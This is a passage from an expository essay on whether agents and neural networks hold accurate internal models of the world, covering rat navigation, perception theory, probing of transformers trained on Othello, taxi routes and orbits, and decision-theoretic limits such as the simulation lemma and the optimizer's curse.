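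Perhaps the model exists only in our description of the agent. Savage's theorem suggests this, because it uses an agent's preferences to construct probabilities that the agent acts as if it held. Richens and colleagues reply that we may be able to construct such probabilities even for a robot that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their own method recovers numbers close to the true ones, so unless that is luck, either the robot or its designer must have learned about the door. They add that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken view of the world, a variant of the theorem recovers that view.

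Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, argue that models depend partly on the observer. They prove that we can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly. The interpretation uses a list of pairs, each made up of one state of the agent and one state of its environment. A pair on the list must always be followed by a pair on the list, and the agent's goal must be met in every pair. We then interpret an agent in a given state as believing that its environment is in one of the states paired with the agent's own.

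Suppose a counter at a car park goes up when a car enters and down when one leaves, and the barrier lifts only if the counter is below 100. We can interpret a reading of 63 as the belief that there are exactly 63 cars inside, and this belief updates correctly when another car enters. But we can also interpret the reading as the belief that there are at most 63 cars inside, because a counter that started too high would also keep the number of cars within the limit. Both interpretations satisfy the theorem, and nothing about the counter makes one more correct than the other.

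The interpretation can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. The theorem lets us say that it believes the door is within the acceptable range, but this belief never changes and explains nothing. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each discovery and guide what the detective does next. Virgo and colleagues think that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the interpretation.

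A similar question arises over the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which applies to anything that a boundary separates from its surroundings. Under the principle's assumptions, a mathematical function links the average state inside the boundary to the average state outside, so a scientist can treat the inside as an estimate of the outside. Friston and his colleagues describe such things as behaving as if they were inferring the causes of what affects them. Critics call this a "map-territory fallacy" because, they say, scientists use the mathematics of inference to model a thing and then conclude that the thing itself makes inferences.

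Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that there are two maps, the scientists' equations and the states inside the thing they describe, and that the principle keeps them apart. In their words, it concerns "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map". This answers the charge of confusion well, since it isn't a mistake to map something that itself makes maps. But it relies on what they call a deflated notion of representation, on which anything we can model as estimating a quantity represents that quantity. They say that, on one reading of the principle, any two things that affect each other hold models of each other in a "very trivial sense". A stone's temperature follows the air's, so on this notion the stone represents the air. The critics can fairly answer that this is not what people mean when they say that a brain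 makes inferences.

Philosophers usually require that a representation be able to be wrong. By that standard, the stone's temperature is a poor candidate, because it has no job it could fail to do. The car park's counter does have a job, and we can test whether the barrier depends on it. If someone sets the counter to 100 by hand, the barrier stays down as if the car park were full, even though it is empty. Richens and colleagues describe researchers who do the same to artificial neural networks, changing the network's internal record of a situation and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A doorstop has nothing inside that we could change in this way. The robot with the list stores only separate answers, so we could alter its choice for one value of r, but we couldn't make it act as if the door had become stiffer without rewriting the list.

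## Do the internal models of animals and machines match the world?

Even if a theorem shows that a capable agent's choices must contain information about its surroundings, we need experiments to find out how accurate that information is in a real rat, person or machine. Psychologists have run such experiments on rats since the 1920s. Computer scientists now run similar ones on neural networks, and they can inspect and alter every part of them.

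### Tolman's rats

*Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), by Edward Tolman of Berkeley, gathers evidence that a rat in a maze learns where things are. Many psychologists in the 1930s thought instead that it learns a chain of responses, such as turning left at a certain corner because turning left there has led to food. In one experiment, some rats found food at the end of a maze every day and gradually made fewer wrong turns. Others found no food for ten days and improved only a little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they took just one more day to do as well as the rats that had always found food. They had apparently learned the layout during the days without food, and used it once there was food to reach.

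Another experiment tested whether rats could find a shortcut. Rats learned a roundabout route to a food box, then the experimenters blocked it and opened 18 new paths leading in different directions. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that a rat with only a chain of responses should take a path close to the old one, while a rat with something like a map should take the one that points towards the food. About 36 per cent of the rats took the path towards the food, far more than chance would give, but most did not, so the article overstates the result by reporting that the rats chose it. A lamp also stood near the food, so some rats may have run towards the light.

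*A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticizes textbooks for presenting this result as final and leaving out the follow-up studies. It notes that in 1996 the biologist Bennett called the idea of a cognitive map no longer useful, and another biologist, Benhamou, wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps. Bennett pointed out that an animal can find a new shortcut more simply, by keeping track of how far and in what direction it has travelled, as desert ants do, or by recognizing a familiar landmark from a new angle. Tolman himself may not have meant a picture in the head. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his paper in the light of later psychology badly distorts it.

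### Place cells and grid cells

Better evidence for maps came from the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its enclosure. Different cells fire in different parts, so a researcher who records enough of these "place cells" can work out where the rat is. In 2005 a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser reported "grid cells" in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor.

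The animals seem to use these signals. In 2020 researchers in London trained mice to lick for a reward at a certain point in a virtual corridor. When the researchers used light to switch on the place cells that normally fire at that point, the mice tended to lick immediately, even though they were somewhere else.

The grid's spacing can change, however. In 2007 Caswell Barry and colleagues moved the walls of a box that their rats knew well. The grid patterns stretched or shrank in the same direction, by about half as much as the box did, and returned to their usual spacing as the rats got used to the new shape. For a while, the same number of grid steps covered a different distance on the floor.

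### Mental maps that break the rules of geometry

When Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in 1978 for the direction from San Diego to Reno, most pointed north-east, but Reno is north-west. People seem to remember that Nevada lies east of California and work out the cities' positions from that.

Some errors, unlike this one, could not appear on any flat map, however badly drawn. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people to estimate the angles at which streets in Cambridge meet. People's estimates were too close to right angles, and their estimates for the angles of a triangle of streets added up to more than 180 degrees. Edward Sadalla and colleagues found in 1980 that people judge an ordinary place to be nearer to a landmark than the landmark is to the place, although the distance is the same in both directions.

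In 2017, William Warren and colleagues built a virtual reality maze with two "wormholes", which moved walkers several metres and turned them through 90 degrees without their noticing. When the walkers later tried to go straight to objects they remembered, they headed roughly where the wormhole routes implied, although no flat map could contain all those positions. Warren's group concluded that people store something more like a network of places, joined by paths with rough lengths and angles. Such a network is usually good enough for finding the way, because walkers can correct their course as landmarks come into view.

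### Seeing what pays

Natural selection favours accurate perception only if it improves what animals do. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks it usually doesn't. Lewandowsky (2015), in *#interfacetheory*, illustrates the idea with a world in which red and green berries are nourishing and blue and yellow ones cause illness. Animals there would evolve to see only two colours, "gred" and "byellue". In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful even though the file itself has no colour or shape.

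Their evidence comes partly from simulated evolution, which *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes. A program created many artificial foragers, each with a random rule that turned the features of a resource into a sensation. The foragers chose among resources with different payoffs, and those that collected more were more likely to have offspring. Each offspring's rule combined those of its two parents, with a few random changes. After many generations, foragers whose sensations followed the payoffs had taken over, and those whose sensations followed the true quantities had almost died out.

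Berke and colleagues explain this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose that saltiness has eight levels, and the share of eggs that hatch at levels 1 to 8 is 0, 20, 60, 100, 100, 60, 20 and 0 per cent. The frog compares two pools chosen at random and picks the one that seems better. It may have only four sensations, so it has to group the levels. Suppose the frog also eats larvae, which prefer fresh water, with 70 at level 1, 60 at level 2, and so on down to none at level 8.

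| Levels that feel the same to the frog | Eggs that hatch | Larvae found |
|---|---|---|
| Similar saltiness: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 62.5% | 47.5 |
| Same egg survival: 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5 | 66.3% | 35.0 |
| None: a separate sensation for each level | 66.3% | 48.1 |

A frog that senses egg survival is better at laying eggs than one that senses saltiness with the same number of sensations. But when it is hungry, it finds no more larvae than it would by choosing at random, because each sensation covers one fresher and one saltier level. For frogs that only ate larvae, sensing payoff would be equivalent to sensing saltiness, because fresher water holds more larvae. Hoffman and colleagues accept that accurate perception can survive when payoff always rises or always falls as the true quantity increases.

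Berke and colleagues ran simulations with several independent goals. As the number of goals grew, the difference between perceivers tuned to payoff and those tuned to truth disappeared. This result assumes that perception can't be retuned for each goal. They argue that human perception is like this, since a stick looks the same whether we want to burn it or fight with it. A frog whose senses changed with its hunger could do well at both tasks without ever sensing saltiness itself. The last row of the table shows that the number of sensations matters too, because a frog with enough of them can perceive accurately without losing any payoff.

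Hoffman and colleagues also make a much larger claim, that space, time and physical objects are only icons. The simulations give this little support. Even the frog that senses egg survival has sensations that stand for real groups of saltiness levels, so it misses a distinction but doesn't make anything up. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that the case against accurate perception rests on misunderstandings about what representation is. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which defends Hoffman's side, replies to those who appeal to measurement that measurement only compares one kind of perception with another. This is Kant's argument again, and it has the same answer, that a comparison can be informative if neither of the things compared controls the other.

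The theory is more convincing about simple animals. Male jewel beetles look for females by their glossy, dimpled brown wing-cases. When people in Australia began throwing away beer bottles with the same look, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females. The cue had worked as long as nothing else around the beetles looked like that.

### A network that learned Othello

In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether networks trained to predict the next word learn anything about the world, or only which words tend to follow which. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip opposing discs trapped in a line. They trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. The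 move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It couldn't have memorized the games, because a network whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the state of the board from the network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the squares, against about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network. To check that the network used this record of the board, they altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*,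 showed that the record is simpler than it had seemed. It marks discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves without a good model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that chose columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

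They therefore designed stricter tests and tried them on networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering. Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

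If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations must be legal after both. On a test of whether the networks followed this rule, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-route network 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-route network's journeys, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes in the journeys would not explain this, because adding mistakes at the same rate to correct journeys produced a map much closer to the real one.

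They then forced the networks to take detours by replacing some turns with other legal turns. Replacing one turn in 100 cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing one in ten cut it to 8 per cent. The random-route network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half the turns replaced, and 74 per cent with three-quarters replaced.

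These networks had the same weakness as the jewel beetles. Training, like natural selection, rewards success on the cases that occur, so success on familiar cases can't show that a model has the right structure.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route network after all. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity, at least nine times out of ten, when the taxi was there. They also changed this activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the network then usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

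According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores more than 4,000 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their codes overlap. Long journeys that are still far from their destination are very rare in the training data. On these journeys, the signal for the true position weakens and the code for another intersection can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. But the score on the continuation test rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so they have not shown that losing track of position explains every failure.

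This changes the conclusion for only one network. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of the intersections to the same standard. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion so far still seems right for that network, which was the best at finding the shortest way.

The random-route network also gives similar codes to intersections that allow the same turns, much as the frog's sensations are grouped by what happens to its eggs. If the network confuses two such intersections, the next turn is still legal, and it often recovers its place. But with enough capacity and varied training, it also learned to tell the intersections apart.

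### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns about the force. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next scored above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

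They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search did find Newton's law when it was used on a program that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

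Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the extra training. When they repeated the experiment, every star in the new examples had the same mass, and the training weakened the network's internal record of each planet's speed and distance. They also fitted a simple readout to the activity of the unchanged network, and its estimates of the force in unfamiliar systems had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After the extra training, the network's own estimates had a correlation of 0.05. Extra training can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, it cut the error in energy estimates from 140 to 18 per cent, although the original network had not learned to predict the explosions well.

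This is good evidence that the orbit network contained more physics than Vafa and colleagues found, though the readout was still wrong by about a quarter on average. It doesn't show that the network used the force to make its predictions. The simple readout might pick up a by-product of some other calculation, which is why Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activity instead of only reading it. Vafa and colleagues can also reply that people do adapt such networks to new tasks by training them further, and that physics lost in the process is of little use to those people.

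*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a different cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network an arbitrary code for each, so it had to learn from the data which intervals were adjacent. It learned this imperfectly, which would make distances hard to calculate.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on actual coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. For short time steps, Newton's law makes two positions enough:

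next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which depends on the force, bends it towards the sun. A network that could use only two positions developed an almost exact internal record of the force, with a score of 0.999. A network that could use 100 positions scored about 0.9 for the force but 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse. This second network seems to have worked as Kepler did, fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing it.

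The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many positions reduces the effect of small errors in a few of them. An ellipse is the correct path for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. But if another star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and the ellipse's dimensions wouldn't determine where it went. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better in such unfamiliar cases. Choosing between the two networks by how well they predict ordinary orbits would favor the one that represents the force less accurately.

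## What does it cost to act on a wrong model?

The networks that predicted orbits did not choose actions, so it was natural to compare them by their prediction errors. For an agent that has to act, a prediction error matters only if it leads to a worse choice. Suppose a driver wants the quicker way across a river and can take either a bridge or a ferry.

| | Bridge (minutes) | Ferry (minutes) | Driver takes | Minutes lost |
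|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 30 | 40 | | |
| Model A | 60 | 80 | bridge | 0 |
| Model B | 36 | 35 | ferry | 10 |

Model A doubles both travel times but still ranks the routes correctly. Model B is never wrong by more than 6 minutes, but a driver who follows it takes the ferry, which is slower. The minutes lost are the decision loss, the true cost of the chosen action minus the true cost of the best one.

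Small prediction errors limit this loss. The driver takes the slower route only if the errors add up to at least the difference between the two travel times, so the loss can't exceed the sum of the errors, which is 11 minutes for Model B. An error that affects both routes equally, such as leaving out the drive to the river, causes no loss.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which the better-fitting model leads to worse choices. A traveller chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost depends on a condition x, such as the weather. The traveller should switch routes at about x = 1. The straight line that best fits the data puts the switch at x = 4, so a traveller who relies on it takes the wrong route when x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse overall but puts the switch in the right place. Liu therefore advises researchers to collect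 data near the switching point. Observations far from it improve the predictions, but the right choice there is already clear.

Some researchers now train models to reduce decision loss directly. This approach learns more slowly than ordinary fitting when the true relationship is among the candidates, because a decision depends on only part of the information in each observation. The case for decision loss is stronger when the candidates don't include the true relationship. The experiments in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) used linear models to predict transport costs that weren't linear. A method that trained its predictions to support good decisions predicted less accurately than its rivals but made better decisions. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same mismatch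 between predictive accuracy and decision quality in machines that learn to act from rewards.

### Errors that add up over many steps

The driver chooses once, but many agents act repeatedly. In 2002 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the simulation lemma, a limit on how far a wrong model can mislead such an agent.

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount γ is less than 1. The policy's value in a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards. It can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99.

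Let P(s′|s) be the true probability that the agent moves from state s to state s′, and let P̂(s′|s) be the probability in the model. Suppose that in every state the differences between P and P̂, summed over all the possible next states, come to at most ε, and that the model gets the rewards r right. The true value V and the model's value V̂ then satisfy

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′).

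Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′).

Call the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state D. The first sum is an average of such gaps, so it is at most D. The second sum is the effect of putting probability on the wrong states. Adding up the differences counts each misplaced piece twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so the model misplaces at most ε/2. Moving that much probability changes the expected value by at most ε/2 times 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

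D ≤ γD + γε/(2(1 − γ)), and so D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

This is the same kind of recursion that bounded the error of a repeated forecast. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the policy's value could be wrong by as much as 49.5 out of a maximum of 100, even though the model misplaces only half a per cent of the probability at each step.

The limit is too pessimistic when ε is large compared with 1 − γ. With ε = 0.05 it is 247.5, more than the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting, since a predicted future that has already departed from the true one can't depart from it again. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the agreement between the two survives each step, and this gives a limit of

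1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For ε = 0.01 this is 33.1, and for ε = 0.05 it is 71.2. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never fails, but its owner's model gives it a 0.5 per cent chance per step of breaking down for good. The machine's value is 100, but 66.9 according to the model. If the model predicted that every breakdown would last a single step, ε would be the same but the machine's value according to the model would be 99.5. So a small error about something permanent can cause a far larger loss than an equally small error about something the agent can recover from.

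Lobel and Parr also show that an agent who picks the best policy according to the model loses at most twice the model's largest error in estimating a policy's value. The factor is two because, as with the two routes, the model can be wrong about both the policy the agent chose and the one it should have chosen.

The lemma assumes the worst error could occur in every state. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the errors along the path the agent takes, so mistakes about states that a policy never reaches don't affect its value. But an agent searching for the best policy will favour policies that lead to states whose value the model overestimates.

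### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in its simplest form in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average, because the option that looks best is the one with the highest error. The excess is 0.56 with two options and 0.85 with three.

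The excess doesn't depend on the options being equally good. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and suppose the analyst chooses option c when the best option is b. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b),

because c has the higher estimate and b has the higher true value. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side, the analyst's disappointment, is zero or more on average.

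The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart. If three options are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 standard errors, and the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. If they are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21, and the analyst does so 92 per cent of the time. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the original paper's figures of 0.22 and 0.05 to a mistake in their simulation.

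Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which may still be a good choice. If all ten options are equally good, the analyst can't pick a wrong one. The harm comes when someone sets a budget based on the estimate, or prefers the winner to a safe alternative worth 1. In auctions, the over-optimistic bidder pays for the mistake directly. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the average winning bid in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01.

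*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that choosing the option a model rates best also favours options the model overrates for reasons other than chance. It examines programs that send refugees to the cities where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. In the paper's simulated data, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard evaluation method estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of real data had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

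Researchers often guard against the curse by choosing a policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other. This removes the effect of luck, because the random errors in the second half are independent of the choice. But a model with the wrong form makes much the same mistake in both halves. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because researchers measure accuracy on past decisions and the new policy makes different ones. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 relied on a predictive model to calculate them. Those gains may still be real. When Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to one of the refugee teams, the team established gains by a method that doesn't need a predictive model and uses only the cases in which the past decision matched the recommended one.

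### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of options of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has a standard error of σ. The corrected value is

m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to m. This can change which option looks best. Suppose past projects have been worth m = 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Project A has an estimate of 50 with a standard error of 1, and project B has an estimate of 60 with a standard error of 10. The corrected values are 49.6 for A and 44 for B, so A is the better choice.

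If the prior is right, the chosen option is worth its corrected value on average, and choosing by corrected values does at least as well on average as choosing by raw estimates. But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation of past projects were 20 instead of 5, the corrected values would be 50 for A and 56 for B, and B would be the better choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people who express their ignorance with a very wide prior correct too little, so some of the curse remains. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where an analyst is supposed to get these probabilities.

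One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves, since the spread of many estimates shows roughly how much the true values differ. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does something similar and lets the amount of correction vary between experiments. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared methods and found none that was best for every purpose. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero, so it doesn't correct the lasting mistakes that Bastani and colleagues describe.

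### Trusting the model anyway

Suppose a farmer can plant a tender crop, which earns 100 if there is no frost and nothing if there is, or a hardy one, which always earns 70. The farmer's model gives frost a probability of 10 per cent, so the tender crop has an expected value of 90. It remains the better choice until the probability of frost passes 30 per cent. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review ways of checking how much a model would have to change before a different option became best. If no credible model gives frost a probability above 30 per cent, the farmer can plant the tender crop without deciding which model is right.

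When the check gives no clear answer, the farmer can still maximize expected value. If the probabilities are right, no other rule does better on average. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the forecasts only need to be calibrated, even if they are wrong about individual cases. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, frost comes on 10 per cent of the nights with a 10 per cent forecast. Full calibration requires far too much data when there are many possible outcomes, but they prove that trusting the forecasts is still the best cautious policy under a much weaker condition. Roughly, the forecasts that lead to each action must be right on average, which agents can check from their own records.

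Past calibration doesn't guarantee future calibration, and a sudden change in climate could make the farmer's records useless. In experiments by Kiyani and colleagues, a more cautious rule did better when conditions shifted and only slightly worse when they didn't. Maximizing expected value also assumes that the agent has listed the possibilities that matter, as in Savage's small worlds.

### Guarding against the worst nearby model

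The economists Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, consider decision makers who know that their models are approximations. Their rule, which they borrowed from engineers, scores each option by imagining an opponent who changes the probabilities to make it look bad but pays for every change. If q is the agent's model, the score is the smallest value, over all alternative models p, of

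(expected payoff under p) + λ × D(p‖q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the price of moving away from q. A lower λ means less trust in the model. For the tender crop, the score is 84 when λ is 100, 75 when it is 50 and 45 when it is 20. The hardy crop always scores 70, so a farmer with a λ of 20 plants it.

This rule's main attraction is that it protects against errors the agent can't describe in advance. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend it to an agent who has several models and fears that all of them are wrong. The paper calls the models near these a "protective belt". Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) added a more general version that includes a Bayesian form. Bocconi University's *When models are wrong* gives the example of a government that must set a carbon tax using climate scenarios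 from different scientific groups.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves that guarding against the worst case never does better than the best ordinary choice if the model is right, and that the guaranteed payoff falls or stays the same as the agent guards against larger disturbances. The agent also has to choose λ, and small differences in λ can decide between the crops. Charles Manski objects in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that such analyses often start from strong assumptions and relax them only modestly. The rule also can't guard against events the model rules out. If the farmer's model gives hail a probability of zero, every model that allows hail is infinitely far away, and no λ will make the farmer consider it.

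### Options that are good enough under many models

Ben-Haim recommends giving up the search for the best option. The agent sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that would still reach it if the estimates were as wrong as possible. In the simplest case, an option's robustness is

(estimate − minimum) / size of a typical error.

Suppose a shopkeeper estimates that one location would earn £100,000 a year, give or take £30,000, and another £80,000, give or take £10,000. A location's robustness is the number of these margins by which its earnings could fall short of the estimate and still meet the shopkeeper's needs. If the shopkeeper needs £60,000, the first location's robustness is 1.33 and the second's is 2, so the second is the better choice. If the shopkeeper needs £75,000, the figures are 0.83 and 0.5, so the first is better.

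This approach suits an agent that must reach a real minimum, such as enough money to pay the rent, and it doesn't require probabilities. It is harder to defend for someone with no particular minimum, because the choice can then depend on an arbitrary threshold. It also measures errors from the original estimates, which the optimizer's curse may already have biased.

A related approach compares options by how they do in the worse cases across a range of models. In a simulation in *YUKTI* (2026), a plan chosen this way had an average loss 98 per cent lower than that of a plan that combined every available measure because its model added up their effects. However, the range of models included diminishing returns from combining measures, which the simpler model left out. An agent couldn't expect as much protection if its range of models didn't account for the mistake that mattered.

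### Learning more before deciding

An agent can also spend resources on improving the model. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) defines the value of information in the standard way, as the expected payoff with the information minus the expected payoff without it. If the farmer could find out before planting whether frost would come, the expected payoff would rise from 90 to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, so the information would be worth 7. If the probability of frost were 30 per cent, the two crops would be equally good and the information would be worth 21. At 1 per cent it would be worth only 0.7. Information is therefore worth most when the decision is close, which fits Liu's advice to collect data near the switching point.

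An agent has to use its current model to judge what it would learn from an experiment. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that a misspecified model can make an experiment look highly informative when it isn't. The agent's own actions can also hide its mistakes. Suppose a stallholder sells cups of lemonade that cost nothing to make, and that at a price of £p she sells 600 − 100p cups a day. She believes she sells 800 − 200p, so she thinks the best price is £2. At that price she expects to sell 400 cups a day, and she does. She earns £800 a day, and because her sales match her prediction, she never finds out that she could earn £900 by charging £3.

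Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that this can happen even to a seller whose model has the right form and who fully accounts for the value of learning. If she is already confident enough in a mistaken belief of this kind, she will probably stay close to it, even if she discounts the future only slightly. Small price changes cost her little but also reveal little about demand, and the value of what they reveal falls as her confidence grows. Outside information, such as a rival's sales at other prices, could correct her belief.

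We can roughly calculate when the stallholder should experiment. Suppose she gives the true demand a 5 per cent chance and her own belief 95 per cent, and that a single day at £3 would settle the question. Both predict 400 sales at £2, so selling at that price will never change these probabilities. She would expect the day at £3 to cost her about £185, since it loses £200 if she is right and gains £100 if she is wrong. The expected gain on each later day is 5 per cent of £100, or £5, so the experiment pays for itself after 37 more days. If she gave the true demand only a 1 per cent chance, it would take 197 days, and she would be right not to try if she was closing the stall at the end of the summer.

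## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

The lemonade seller could work out the demand for her lemonade without putting herself into the model. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce considered a map that has to include itself. He imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing an exact map of England on it. The map is now part of England, so it must show itself. That smaller map must contain a smaller one still, and so on without end.

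Suppose the scale is 1 to 1,000. England is roughly 600 kilometres long, so the map is 600 metres long and the map inside it is 60 centimetres long. The next three are 0.6 millimetres, 0.6 micrometres and 0.6 nanometres long, and the last is only a few atoms long. The one after that would be much smaller than an atom.

Royce admitted that nobody could make such a map. He used it to illustrate the mathematician Richard Dedekind's new definition of infinity, under which a collection is infinite if we can pair all its members one to one with the members of just a part of it, as we can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers. If England has a finite number of smallest parts, we can't pair them all with the parts of one patch of its ground. Korzybski took his remark about ideal maps from this passage, but Edney objects on Mapping as Process that Royce was writing about infinity, not representation.

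Royce also noted that the maps would converge on a single point. That point is the only place on the map that lies exactly on top of the spot it represents.

### A notebook and a lamp

An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ memory states. If the world consists of those n bits and k others that vary freely, it has 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ states, so each memory state is compatible with 2ᵏ world states. Suppose the agent's memory is a notebook with two squares, each filled or blank, and the rest of the world is a lamp. The notebook has four possible contents, but the world has eight possible states, because the lamp can be on or off whatever the notebook contains.

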